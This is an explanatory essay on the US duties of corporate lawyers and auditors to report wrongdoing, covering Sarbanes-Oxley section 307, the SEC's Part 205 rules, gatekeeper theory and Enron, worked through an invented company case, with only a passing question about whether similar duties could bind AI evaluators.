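# Duties of corporate lawyers and auditors to report wrongdoing, and whether similar duties could bind evaluators of AI systems

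## Why lawyers and auditors were given duties to report

United States law requires lawyers and auditors who serve public companies to report wrongdoing by their clients. A lawyer who comes across evidence of a serious violation must take it to the company's senior officers and, if they do not deal with it, to the board of directors. An auditor who finds an illegal act must also tell the board, and if the board does nothing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, must be told. Congress created the auditor's duty in 1995 and, in July 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed, ordered the SEC to create the lawyer's. A similar question now is whether outside organisations that test artificial intelligence systems should have to report dangerous behaviour they find.

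Both duties address the difficulty that boards and regulators have in learning about wrongdoing. Directors learn about their company mainly from its managers, and the SEC relies largely on filings that the same managers prepare. If the managers are breaking the law, they control what the board and the SEC see. Wrongdoing is harder to hide from outside professionals, because lawyers draft the contracts and auditors examine the books. In a memo dated 6 December 2000, for instance, lawyers described the ploys that Enron's traders were using during California's energy crisis. At least one of the ploys "may have contributed" to a statewide power shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Lawyer Says He Issued Warning to Enron*. The public did not see the memo until 2002, when federal energy regulators released it.

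### Duties, permissions and rewards

An issuer is a company that must file reports with the SEC because its securities trade publicly or are registered with the agency. A gatekeeper is an outside professional who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding cooperation the company needs. Reporting up, which lawyers also call up-the-ladder reporting, means telling successively higher authorities inside the company, ending with the board. Reporting out means telling someone outside the company, usually a regulator.

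The law can require people who know of wrongdoing to report it, permit them to report it, or reward them for doing so. A duty makes silence an offence. A permission only removes the penalty for speaking, so a lawyer who may disclose a client's fraud but keeps quiet because the client pays well has broken no rule. A reward also leaves the choice open but adds a financial reason to report. The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress set up in 2010, pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. A duty also lets professionals tell an angry client that the law gave them no choice, which they could not say if they were only permitted to report.

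### Whom the lawyer serves and whom the auditor serves

A corporate lawyer's client is the company, not any officer or director. This is easy to forget because executives hire the lawyer, give the instructions and approve the bills. Halper, Hogan and colleagues (2022), in *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, treat the lawyer's duty to the company as settled, and add that the lawyer must act in the company's best interest even when senior management is behind the violation. Reporting up, to more senior people within the company, therefore doesn't breach confidentiality. The chief executive and the board are both part of the client, so a lawyer who bypasses the chief executive to reach the board is still talking to the client. Reporting out, to someone outside the company, is different because the information leaves the client.

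Attorney-client privilege and the ethical duty of confidentiality both limit what a lawyer can report outside the company, and people often confuse them. Privilege is a rule of evidence that stops a court or an agency from forcing anyone to reveal confidential communications made to get legal advice. The duty of confidentiality is much wider. It covers nearly everything the lawyer learns in the course of the work, from any source, and it applies outside legal proceedings as well as in them. For example, a sales ledger that a lawyer reads while preparing a filing is not privileged, so the SEC can demand it from the company, but the lawyer may not volunteer it unless an exception to confidentiality applies. Privilege is usually justified on the grounds that people will speak frankly to a lawyer only if they don't fear disclosure. Opponents of reporting duties make the same argument for confidentiality.

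The company pays for the audit, but the auditor writes the opinion for investors, who rely on it when deciding whether to believe the accounts. Halper and colleagues note that American lawyers commonly describe auditors as "public watchdogs", and a company's conversations with its auditor are not covered by attorney-client privilege. *Beware of the Watchdog* (Alzola 2017) contrasts this with the lawyer's role before 2002, which was zealous advocacy. Lawyers owed loyalty to the client, not to investors, and certified nothing. Auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, but of a weaker kind. Requiring auditors to report conflicted with fewer principles than requiring lawyers to, which may be part of the reason Congress dealt with auditors first.

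### Kraakman's conditions

The standard theory of all this comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. He asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit from it, but who could have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. He called this gatekeeper liability. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for it, and they are worth trying out on lawyers and auditors:

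- There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Corporate fraud often fits. A manager whose company will fail without the fraud may prefer a possible prosecution later to certain ruin now, and a fine on the company falls on shareholders who did nothing.
- Private incentives to keep the gate must be missing or inadequate. A law firm or audit firm has a reputation to protect, but the managers it might have to obstruct are usually the people who send it work. Lawsuits do not fill the gap either. Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, points to the doctrine of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), which blocks claims against gatekeepers for negligence and breach of contract, and wants courts to rethink how they apply it.
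- Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. An issuer needs an audit opinion for its annual report, so an auditor's refusal hurts. A lawyer's refusal hurts less if another firm will do the work.
- Legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. This is where lawyers do well, since they have the papers in front of them already. *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* bases its case for gatekeeping duties on exactly this saving.

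Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. A gatekeeper who fears punishment will ask honest clients more questions and turn some away. Alzola cites a possible example from auditing. A member of the board that has overseen American auditors since 2002 said some small public companies were finding it harder to hire or keep one of the four largest audit firms.

Zittrain relates Kraakman's names for several roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad by some simple test. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and uses it to monitor and influence the client's conduct. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. Lawyers and auditors are natural chaperones because they know the client's business and the rules that bind it. A duty to report out requires the chaperone to become a whistleblower when persuasion fails. A client who expects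 exposure may stop confiding in the chaperone, who then has less to report and less influence. The theory does not determine how large this effect is in practice.

Kraakman thought that the law must generally punish gatekeepers for failure rather than pay them for success because, as Alzola explains, outsiders can see when a gatekeeper failed to prevent a fraud but cannot verify the frauds a gatekeeper prevented. Rewards become workable where the gatekeeper's contribution is easy to observe. A report to a regulator is very easy to observe, so by Kraakman's reasoning the law could use rewards to encourage reporting out. Rewards would not work for a lawyer who talks a chief executive out of a false filing, because outsiders would have no evidence of what the lawyer prevented.

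The theory has its critics. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that punishing gatekeepers only supplements punishing the guilty individuals and their firms, and is worthwhile only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That depends on many conditions that are hard to establish to a sceptic. Alzola also objects on grounds of fairness, since the law punishes an intermediary because it cannot deter the culprit. *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* finds the research on their performance mixed, with most of it suggesting that general counsel (a company's own chief lawyers) will act against material illegality but tolerate much aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. Kraakman's conditions are therefore more useful for telling a legislator what to ask than for supplying the answers, and Congress acted in response to scandal rather than theory.

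### Thirty years of attempts

The SEC tried to impose duties on lawyers long before it had a statute for doing so. In 1972 it sued over the merger of National Student Marketing Corporation and named lawyers among the defendants. As the merger was closing in 1969, the auditors had reported that the interim accounts needed large corrections. Shareholders had already voted on the strength of those accounts, but the lawyers let the deal close. The SEC argued that they should have insisted on telling the shareholders and, if the clients refused, told the agency. A federal court held in 1978 that the lawyers for the acquired company should at least have spoken up at the closing. Because they had done nothing, the judge saw no need to decide how far their duty went, including whether they had to tell the SEC.

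The SEC came closer to a general rule in 1981, in a disciplinary case against two securities lawyers, Carter and Johnson. Their client, a telephone equipment company, had repeatedly ignored their advice to disclose its financial trouble. The SEC dismissed the case against them but announced a standard for the future. Under that standard, a lawyer who knows that a client is substantially and continually failing to make required disclosures must take prompt steps to end the failure, which could include going to the board or resigning. This was an early outline of the duty to report up, twenty-one years before section 307. The SEC asked for public comment on the standard but never made it a formal rule.

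Hundreds of American savings institutions then failed in the savings-and-loan crisis. In a 1990 opinion about one of the worst failures, Lincoln Savings and Loan, Judge Stanley Sporkin asked where the accountants and lawyers had been and why none of them had acted to stop the overreaching. In March 1992 the federal savings-and-loan regulator brought charges against Lincoln's New York law firm, Kaye Scholer, accusing it of keeping damaging facts from bank examiners. The regulator also froze the firm's assets, and the firm settled for $41 million within about a week. The case frightened many lawyers, but no court ever ruled on the regulator's theory, and a settlement made under an asset freeze is weak evidence of what the law required.

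The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which was mostly about curbing shareholder lawsuits, also gave auditors a statutory duty to report. It added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, under which an auditor must report an illegal act to the company's board, and the matter goes to the SEC if the company does not correct it. The next year, two legal scholars, Richard Painter and Jennifer Duggan, proposed similar disclosure obligations for lawyers. Halper and colleagues trace the later campaign for a lawyers' rule to Painter and Duggan's article.

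The organised bar had been moving away from disclosure. In 1974 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt for their own lawyers, dropped language requiring a lawyer to disclose a fraud committed with the lawyer's services if the client refused to put it right, and replaced it with wording that required silence. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) describes how the ABA's governing body then repeatedly voted down proposals to permit disclosure, by fairly narrow margins, the last time in August 2001. Most states had declined to follow the ABA, and by 2002 their rules permitted disclosure in some circumstances. There was little enforcement, however. Cramton and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which state authorities had disciplined a securities lawyer at a big firm who had not already been convicted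 of a crime. They were advocates of reform, but so few cases are hard to reconcile with the bar's own defence that the states were dealing with the problem.

### Enron and section 307

At its peak in 2000, Enron was the seventh largest company in the United States, worth $70 billion according to Congressional Digest's *Enron Fallout* (2002). A year later it was bankrupt, and its shares had fallen from $80 to less than $1.

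In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, gave the chairman, Kenneth Lay, a memo warning of dubious accounting. Days later a lawyer at Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, wrote to the company's in-house counsel about how to handle employees who raised such questions, the Associated Press (2002) reported. A congressman leading one of the investigations said the company had been asking what would happen if it fired Watkins. Enron had Vinson & Elkins look into her allegations but told the firm not to examine the transactions or the accounting decisions of Enron's auditor, Andersen. At a hearing covered in the Los Angeles Times report *Panel Accuses Enron's Lawyers of a Cover-Up*, the chairman of the investigating subcommittee asked how such an inquiry would look different from a cover-up. Enron's former general counsel denied taking part in a cover-up.

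In February 2002, the law professor Susan Koniak put Judge Sporkin's old question, "Where were the lawyers?", to the Senate Judiciary Committee and said that everyone was now asking it again (*Testimony of Prof. Susan P. Koniak*). *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* (Moser and Keller, 2004) describes the eventual statute as Congress's response to that question.

It is less clear that reporting up would have saved Enron. Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen, whose argument Moser and Keller relate, observed that the directors already had information about many of the suspect transactions. The directors had approved them, and had waived the company's ethics code so that the chief financial officer could take part in at least one of the vehicles involved. Fisch and Rosen also argued that lawyers in the next such case will probably either lack credible evidence of a violation, and so have nothing to report, or be complicit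 in the fraud, and so already face punishment under other laws. This leaves out innocent lawyers who have the evidence but would rather not make trouble, who are the people a duty is meant for. But the point about the directors is strong, because reporting up can only work if someone further up is willing to act. Watkins's warning reached the chairman and achieved very little. Moser and Keller mention observers who thought that in some other corporate failures of the time the information had never reached the board, and the case for the duty is much better in those failures.

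A group of law professors wrote to the SEC asking it to require lawyers to report wrongdoing up the corporate hierarchy. Moser and Keller date the letter to March 2002, and Halper and colleagues put the number of professors at 40. Senator John Edwards, a North Carolina Democrat and former trial lawyer, took up the cause. On 18 June he gave a speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *The Ethical Responsibility of Lawyers After Enron*, and wrote to the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, warning that Congress would act if the agency did not.

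Neither the House nor the Senate version of the post-Enron reform bill originally addressed lawyers' conduct. Edwards offered his provision on the Senate floor in July as amendment No. 4187, which the Congressional Record (2002) lists with the description "to address rules of professional responsibility for attorneys". He told the Senate that some lawyers had forgotten they were responsible to the companies and shareholders they represent, not to the executives.

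The ABA lobbied against the proposal, arguing that the regulation of lawyers belonged to the states. *Balancing act*, an opposing article in the Daily Journal, complained that the proposal micromanaged the profession, because the ABA's model rule on corporate clients already required lawyers to act on serious violations and let them decide how. The article also warned that lawyers could lose their licences for failing to uncover a violation. The enacted text is milder than that, since it requires lawyers to report evidence but not to look for it. The complaint about micromanagement was accurate, because the sponsors wanted to remove lawyers' discretion over how to respond.

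The Senate added Edwards's amendment hours before passing its version of the bill, on 15 July according to the Congressional Research Service's comparison *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Ten days later it approved the final text by 99 votes to 0 (Voteview, 2002), and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The amendment had become section 307, which gave the SEC 180 days to issue "minimum standards of professional conduct" for lawyers who appear and practise before it on behalf of issuers. The standards had to require lawyers to report evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or a "similar violation" to the company's chief lawyer or chief executive. If that officer did not respond appropriately, the lawyer would have to go to the board or to a committee of outside directors. Section 307 did not mention reporting outside the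 company.

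## What a company's lawyer must report, and to whom

The SEC implemented section 307 through rules known as Part 205, after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations. It published a draft in November 2002, received 167 comment letters, and adopted the final version on 29 January 2003, effective that August. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) sets out the rules and the agency's reasons for them. The draft would also have required some lawyers to alert the SEC, but the agency postponed that requirement and adopted the duty to report up.

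An invented case shows how the duty works. Tarnbrook Instruments, an issuer that makes laboratory equipment, reported revenue of $80 million for the quarter ending 30 September 2025. On 12 January 2026, an associate at its outside law firm is helping draft the annual report, which Tarnbrook plans to file on 2 March. In a folder of sales contracts, she finds two side letters, private agreements that change the terms of a sale. Tarnbrook's head of sales signed them on 29 September. They let two distributors return any equipment they haven't sold within six months, but Tarnbrook counted the full $10 million from these sales as revenue. If none of that money should have been counted, the true figure was $70 million and Tarnbrook overstated its revenue by about 14 per cent.

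### Which lawyers have the duty

Section 307 applies to lawyers "appearing and practicing" before the SEC, a phrase that Part 205 defines to include far more than arguing cases at hearings. It covers lawyers who do any business with the SEC on an issuer's behalf or represent an issuer in an SEC investigation or proceeding. It also covers lawyers who give securities-law advice about a document when they have notice that it will go to the SEC, or who advise an issuer on whether it has to file something. The rules cover the associate because she is giving securities-law advice on an annual report, even though she will never sign it or speak to an SEC official.

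The ABA wanted to limit the rules to lawyers with significant responsibility for a company's securities compliance or its legal compliance generally. A group of 50 academics objected that if only the lawyers who signed filings had duties, managers would keep lawyers' signatures off filings. The SEC kept the broad definition but added a notice requirement, so a lawyer who drafts a sales contract without knowing that it will be attached to a filing has no duty under Part 205.

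The definition is less clear at its edges. Suppose an environmental lawyer supplies a paragraph for the annual report stating that a factory complies with pollution law, despite having evidence that it does not. Cramton and colleagues point out that the rules cover advice "in respect of" securities law, which could mean advice about securities law or advice relevant to it. Only the second reading would cover the environmental lawyer. Cramton and colleagues want the SEC to adopt that reading because investors would care about the pollution. But the first reading is closer to the words' ordinary meaning, so the lawyer could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't apply.

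The lawyer must also have an attorney-client relationship with the issuer. The SEC added this condition to exclude employees who have a law licence but do other work. Cramton and colleagues worry that it may also exclude lawyers who formally represent someone close to the issuer. One firm allegedly gave Enron substantial legal advice while representing only its chief financial officer and some special-purpose entities. Part 205 partly addresses this problem by treating any entity that an issuer controls as the issuer, if the lawyer works for that entity on behalf of the issuer or for the issuer's benefit. But lawyers could still dispute whether the issuer controlled the entity.

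Foreign lawyers can avoid the rules by not advising on American law, or by consulting an American lawyer when they do. But the rules apply to a Canadian lawyer who independently advises an issuer on an SEC filing.

Part 205 puts its duties on individual lawyers, not on law firms. Cramton and colleagues argue that this gives firms a reason to split up their work. If one associate saw the side letters and another saw only Tarnbrook's revenue figures, perhaps neither would have evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC dealt with a similar problem in 1979, when it disciplined a law firm whose partners collectively knew of questionable transactions but had no system for getting that knowledge to the people preparing the client's filings. Part 205 doesn't require firms to have such a system. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their subordinates comply, but subordinates who each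 hold only part of the evidence have nothing to report until someone combines it.

### When the duty starts

A material violation is a material breach of federal or state securities law, a material breach of fiduciary duty, or a "similar material violation" of any other federal or state law. Fiduciary breaches include abuse of trust, neglect of duty and the approval of unlawful transactions. Violations of foreign law don't count. The SEC left "material" undefined because the word already has a settled meaning in securities law, which is roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A 14 per cent overstatement of quarterly revenue should easily qualify. The rules cover violations by any officer, director, employee or agent as well as by the company, so the overstatement would count even if the head of sales acted alone.

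A lawyer must report once they become aware of "evidence of a material violation", even if they have no proof. Part 205 defines this as credible evidence that would make it "unreasonable, under the circumstances, for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The violation may be past, ongoing or about to occur. Cramton and colleagues found this definition hard to read aloud. It is easier to follow as two separate tests.

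The SEC said that a "reasonably likely" violation must be more than a mere possibility but need not be more likely than not. According to Cramton and colleagues, members of the SEC's staff put the probability at 20 to 40 per cent, though they did not claim to speak for the agency.

The other test concerns disagreement among lawyers. The SEC used the double negative to allow for a range of reasonable conclusions. Suppose the threshold is 30 per cent, and prudent and competent lawyers who saw the same evidence would put the chance of a violation anywhere between 15 and 60 per cent. Nobody has to report, because a lawyer could reasonably say 15 per cent. The duty begins only when the lowest reasonable estimate reaches the threshold, and by then a typical lawyer might put the chance well above half. The staff's range of 20 to 40 per cent therefore makes the duty sound easier to trigger than it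 is.

Cramton and colleagues had proposed a simpler test, under which lawyers would report whatever a prudent and competent lawyer, acting reasonably, would conclude was credible evidence of a material violation. They argue that the SEC's version requires almost nothing, because lawyers know how to find an innocent reading of bad facts, and the SEC can punish a lawyer only if it proves that reading was unreasonable. They are right that this is a heavy burden, but the rule still requires some reports, because some evidence has no reasonable innocent reading and a lawyer's sincere belief in an unreasonable one is no excuse. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted a rule that would have accepted that excuse, by requiring a report only from a lawyer who actually believed that there was a violation.

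The associate at Tarnbrook's law firm probably has evidence of a material violation. The SEC said that lawyers need not report gossip, hearsay or innuendo, but she has letters signed by the head of sales and dated a day before the quarter ended. She can also see that the reported revenue includes the full $10 million, so Tarnbrook's accountants made no allowance for the return rights. Her duty to report starts on 12 January. It probably would not have started if she had found only unsigned drafts.

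Part 205 doesn't define "becomes aware" or require lawyers to look for wrongdoing. If the associate had found a folder labelled "side letters" and not opened it, she probably wouldn't have broken the rule. Other law can be stricter. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against a law firm whose lawyers had heard plausible allegations that a bank's president was defrauding the bank, and had accepted his explanation without looking further. Cramton and colleagues want "becomes aware" to include recklessness, as the law on aiding fraud does. A court might agree, although the words seem to cover only what a lawyer actually noticed.

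### Up the ladder

The associate has the lightest duty. A subordinate lawyer complies with Part 205 by reporting to the lawyer who supervises the work, who then takes over the duty. On 12 January she tells the partner about the letters, which fulfils her duty. If she reasonably believes that the partner has failed to comply, she may take the matter further herself, but she doesn't have to.

Lawyers who work directly under a company's general counsel do not get this relief. The SEC gave the example of a deputy general counsel who reports evidence to the general counsel and gets no appropriate response. The deputy must then report the evidence to the directors.

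The partner must report "forthwith" to Tarnbrook's general counsel, or to the general counsel and the chief executive together. Section 307 named either officer, but Part 205 doesn't let a lawyer choose the chief executive alone. On 14 January the partner telephones the general counsel, and a call is enough. The SEC had proposed requiring lawyers and general counsel to keep records of reports and responses, but dropped the idea because almost all the comments on it were hostile. Commenters said that managers would be less candid with a lawyer who was taking notes, and that the notes would help anyone who later sued the company. The partner would still be wise to write a memo. The SEC mentioned an associate at another firm who got out of a lawsuit because he had written down his reasons for resigning. If nobody keeps a record, outsiders will find it hard to establish later who reported what.

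The general counsel must then make whatever inquiry she reasonably believes is appropriate. If she decides there was no violation, she must tell the partner and explain why. Unless she reasonably believes there was none, she must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and tell the partner what it has done. At Tarnbrook, she asks the head of sales, who says the distributors never meant to use the letters. On 2 February she tells the partner that there was no violation.

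The partner now has to judge whether this is an "appropriate response". Part 205 says that a response is appropriate if it leads the reporting lawyer reasonably to believe any one of the following:

- There is no material violation.
- The company has adopted appropriate measures to stop, prevent or remedy the violation and to make another one less likely.
- With the consent of the board or a suitable committee of directors, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either substantially carried out that lawyer's recommendations or received the lawyer's advice that there is a "colorable defense" to use in any investigation or proceeding.

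Some commenters wanted reporting lawyers to be able to rely completely on the general counsel's assurance. The SEC refused, because a company could then end any matter by having its general counsel reply that there was no violation. The assurance is relevant, but so are the strength of the evidence, the severity of the apparent violation and the scope of the investigation. Tarnbrook's general counsel has questioned only the man who signed the letters, so the partner can't reasonably believe that nothing is wrong.

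He must therefore report to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the company's accounts and auditors, and he does so on 9 February. If Tarnbrook had no audit committee, he would report to another committee made up entirely of directors who do not work for the company, or to the full board if there were no such committee. So at a company with an audit committee, Part 205 never requires the lawyer to tell the rest of the board.

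A lawyer who reasonably believes that it would be futile to report to the general counsel and the chief executive may go straight to the directors. The partner could have done this on 14 January if, for example, he had learned that both officers had approved the side letters. But lawyers who get no appropriate response from the directors must explain their dissatisfaction to the directors, the general counsel and the chief executive, even though they had bypassed those two officers. Cramton and colleagues think that this requirement discourages reports when senior officers are involved in the violation.

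Suppose that on 20 February the audit committee tells the partner, without giving a reason, that it will do nothing. On 23 February he explains to the directors, the general counsel and the chief executive why he finds this inadequate. His duty to report then ends, a week before Tarnbrook files an annual report that repeats the inflated revenue. Part 205 permits him to tell the SEC in some circumstances, but does not require him to do so or to resign. Other law still forbids him to help with a filing he knows is fraudulent. If Tarnbrook dismisses him and he reasonably believes his reports were the reason, he may tell the board.

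### How a lawyer can stop early

The partner's duty could have ended sooner in several ways, most of them harmless. If the general counsel had investigated properly, corrected the published revenue and disciplined the head of sales, the partner would have had no reason to go to the audit committee. It is more troubling that a colourable defence could also have ended his duty.

A colourable defence is an argument that a lawyer may properly put to a court or agency. It needs some basis in fact, and a basis in existing law or in a good-faith case for changing the law, but it doesn't need to be likely to succeed. Cramton and colleagues quote the Boston litigator Harvey Silverglate's test for whether an argument was frivolous: "if nobody in the office giggles, it passes muster".

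Instead of questioning the head of sales, Tarnbrook's general counsel could get the audit committee's consent on 20 January to have a second law firm review the side letters. Suppose the second firm learns that the two distributors have never returned equipment before. It could therefore argue that Tarnbrook was entitled to expect no returns and to count the full $10 million, though it privately gives the argument a one in ten chance of succeeding. On 2 February it advises Tarnbrook that it may use this defence if the SEC ever investigates. Once the partner learns of the advice, he has received an appropriate response and need do nothing more, even though nobody has corrected the revenue figure and the SEC may never investigate.

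Cramton and colleagues object that the SEC took a standard from litigation and applied it to private advice, where there is no opponent or judge to test a weak argument. A company is liable in a civil securities case if the evidence makes a violation more likely than not, so it can have a colourable defence and still be very likely to lose. They also find gaps in the wording. A lawyer who says that he "may" assert a defence might only suspect that one exists. "A" defence might answer a federal claim but not a state one, or might be only that the time limit for suing has passed.

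The SEC foresaw the main danger, which was that a general counsel could avoid the directors by hiring another lawyer to come up with a weak defence, so it required the consent of the board or a committee. This safeguard ensures that some directors at least know there is something to review. But directors can consent to a review without seeing the evidence, and Part 205 does not require anyone to show them the letters or tell them how weak the defence is. The SEC also said that a company has no right to use a lawyer to conceal ongoing violations or plan new ones. This is correct as general law, but the definition of an appropriate response does not include it.

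The SEC had good reason to mention defences, since it did not want the rules to stop lawyers from defending companies in SEC proceedings. Cramton and colleagues shared this concern but proposed a narrower solution, a sentence stating that the rules do not prevent advocates in a proceeding or government investigation from presenting any colourable defence. This would have protected the advocate without releasing the lawyer who first found the evidence from the duty to report it.

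The second firm's lawyers have a separate exemption from reporting to the directors. Lawyers the general counsel hires to investigate need not go to the directors if they report their results to her and she passes them on to the directors. She need not pass them on if she and the investigators all reasonably believe that there was no violation. Lawyers she hires to defend the company are exempt as long as they have a colourable defence and she keeps the directors informed about the proceeding. Commenters had warned that companies would hesitate to hire investigators who might themselves trigger a report.

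### Complaints about complexity

Many practising lawyers complained instead that the rules required judgements no lawyer could make with confidence. One law firm called the requirement to decide whether a violation is about to occur an "impossibly predictive standard". Others asked how a lawyer could tell whether a company had punished someone enough. An association of in-house lawyers objected that the rules would hold non-specialists to the standard of a securities expert.

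The final text partly answers these complaints. When the SEC judges a lawyer, it takes into account the lawyer's skills and experience, the time available and whether there were colleagues to consult, among other circumstances, so it should not treat the associate as an expert on revenue accounting. Part 205 defines a "reasonable" belief as one that is not unreasonable, which leaves room for honest mistakes. The company also gets a reasonable time to finish fixing the problem before the lawyer has to report it higher up in the company.

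Commenters also expected many inquiries to be inconclusive, and the rules are less helpful in those cases. If the general counsel investigates thoroughly and still can't tell whether the side letters were in force, the partner may be unable to believe that there was no violation, and the company may see nothing to remedy. That leaves a review by a second lawyer, and Cramton and colleagues suspect that the SEC added the colourable defence partly to deal with such cases. They would have preferred to require stronger evidence before a lawyer goes to the board. The partner would then go to the directors only if the evidence was still substantial after the inquiry, but a barely plausible defence would not release him from that duty.

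The phrase "reasonably likely" is probably unclear, since critics who disagree about how strict the duty should be both find it so. The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms, told the SEC that most lawyers would take it to mean more likely than not. The SEC explains that a lower probability is enough, but it does so in its commentary, not in the rule itself. Cramton and colleagues wanted a much tougher duty than the insurer did, but they agree that an accused lawyer could use the ordinary meaning as a defence, and they want the SEC to write its own meaning into the rule.

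The complaints about cost and workload are weaker. An insurance carrier predicted that the rules could raise lawyers' malpractice premiums by 10 to 50 per cent, but it was commenting on the draft. The final rules state that only the SEC can enforce them, so clients and shareholders cannot sue over a breach. Another commenter feared that general counsel would receive more reports than they could process. That seems doubtful, because the rules excuse lawyers from reporting whenever a reasonable colleague could conclude that a violation was unlikely.

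### The compliance committee

Under Part 205, a company can relieve its lawyers of having to judge its response to a report by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. The committee must include at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who do not work for the company. An audit committee that meets these requirements can serve as the compliance committee. The compliance committee must have written procedures for handling reports confidentially. It decides whether to investigate, recommends a response by majority vote, and tells the general counsel, the chief executive and the board what it found. It cannot order the board to act, but it may notify the SEC if the company fails in an important respect to follow its recommendation.

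If Tarnbrook had such a committee, the partner could report to it on 14 January and do nothing more. He would not have to judge its response or even find out what it was. The general counsel could also pass his report to the committee instead of making her own inquiry. But the committee has to exist before the report, so Tarnbrook could not create one in January to deal with the side letters.

Under this arrangement the evidence reaches independent directors at the first step, which the ordinary route doesn't guarantee, but the lawyer who found it no longer has to press for an answer. This works well if the directors are diligent, but nobody outside the committee has a duty to notice if they aren't.

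The SEC encouraged companies to form these committees but did not know how many would. Some commenters expected directors to refuse to serve because of the burden and risk. Others expected the committees to be popular because they relieved lawyers of responsibility. To estimate paperwork costs, the SEC first assumed that a quarter of about 18,200 issuers would form one, then lowered this to 20 per cent, or 3,640, in the final version. Both figures are forecasts and do not show how many companies actually formed the committees.

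The figure is lower because the SEC thought companies would have less use for a committee now that it had put off its proposal to make lawyers alert the agency. Under that proposal, a committee would have spared a company's lawyers from deciding whether to go to the SEC. Without the proposal, a committee still saves lawyers some worry about whether a response is adequate, but it gives directors extra work, so they have little incentive to set one up.

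### Model Rule 1.13(b)

Lawyers for issuers must also obey the professional rules of their state. Part 205 sets a minimum that states may exceed, but it prevails over state rules that conflict with it. The nearest equivalent in the ABA's model rules is Rule 1.13(b), which covers lawyers who represent organisations.

Before August 2003, Rule 1.13(b) applied when a lawyer knew that someone in the organisation was breaking the law in a way that was likely to cause the organisation substantial injury. The lawyer had to "proceed as is reasonably necessary in the best interest of the organization". The rule listed four factors to consider and three measures the lawyer "may" take, the last of which was to refer the matter to higher authority. Opponents of section 307 had relied on this rule. Cramton and colleagues think it required lawyers to go up the hierarchy when that was necessary to prevent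 harm, but they report that many lawyers thought it let them choose what to do, including nothing. Courts and ethics committees had rarely interpreted the rule, and the ABA's annotated edition cited no cases on it.

The ABA's governing body narrowly voted to change the rule in August 2003, the month Part 205 took effect. Cramton and colleagues think the ABA acted partly because it hoped to discourage further federal regulation of lawyers, by the SEC or anyone else. Lawyers must now refer the matter to higher authority, and to the highest authority if circumstances warrant it, unless they reasonably believe that the organisation's best interest does not require this.

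| | Rule 1.13(b) before August 2003 | Rule 1.13(b) as amended | Part 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Knowledge of a violation | Knowledge of a violation | Credible evidence that a violation is reasonably likely |
| Which violations count | Those related to the lawyer's work and likely to injure the organisation substantially | The same | Any material violation, even if only investors suffer |
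| What the lawyer must do | Act in the organisation's best interest, with going higher as one option | Go higher, unless the organisation's best interest does not require it | Tell the general counsel, then the directors if there is no appropriate response |
| Where the ladder ends | The highest authority, if the lawyer chooses to go there | The highest authority, if the matter is serious enough | The audit committee or, failing that, other independent directors or the full board |

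Tarnbrook's partner could plausibly say that he had no duty under either version of Rule 1.13(b) on 12 January, because he had strong evidence of a violation but didn't know whether the letters were in force. Under a comment on the amended rule, lawyers cannot ignore the obvious, so his duty may begin a little earlier. Once he knows, the amended rule is in one way stricter than Part 205, because a colourable defence does not end his duty. His own view of the company's best interest can still end it, and Cramton and colleagues count this among seven limits that would make the amended rule hard to enforce. When they wrote in 2004, most states still had the older version.

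## Noisy withdrawal: whether a lawyer must alert the regulator

Part 205 requires nothing more of Tarnbrook's partner once he has objected to the audit committee's refusal to act. The SEC's draft rules of November 2002 would also have required him to make a noisy withdrawal, which means resigning as the company's lawyer and telling the regulator so, without revealing the client's secrets.

*Comments of Professor Thomas D. Morgan* traces noisy withdrawal, which the SEC proposed to make a duty, to the ABA's model rules of the 1980s. The ABA's governing body had refused to let lawyers reveal a client's fraud, mainly because litigators objected. Late in the process, the drafters added a comment to the confidentiality rule that let a lawyer signal that something was wrong without explaining what. Delegates paid less attention to the comments than to the rules, so it passed. Morgan, who teaches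 professional responsibility at George Washington University, considers noisy withdrawal a second-best political compromise.

### Resigning, notifying and disaffirming

The SEC set a higher threshold for reporting out than for reporting up. A lawyer had to alert the agency only if all of these conditions held:

- The lawyer had reported evidence of a material violation up the ladder and had not received an appropriate response within a reasonable time.
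- The lawyer reasonably believed that a material violation was under way or about to occur. Suspicious evidence was not enough if the lawyer did not actually believe there was a violation.
- The violation was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

A false statement in an old filing counted as a continuing violation while the company left it uncorrected and investors might still rely on it. If the violation had ended, the lawyer could take the same steps but did not have to, because the SEC reasoned that a lawyer's silence would not assist a violation that was already over.

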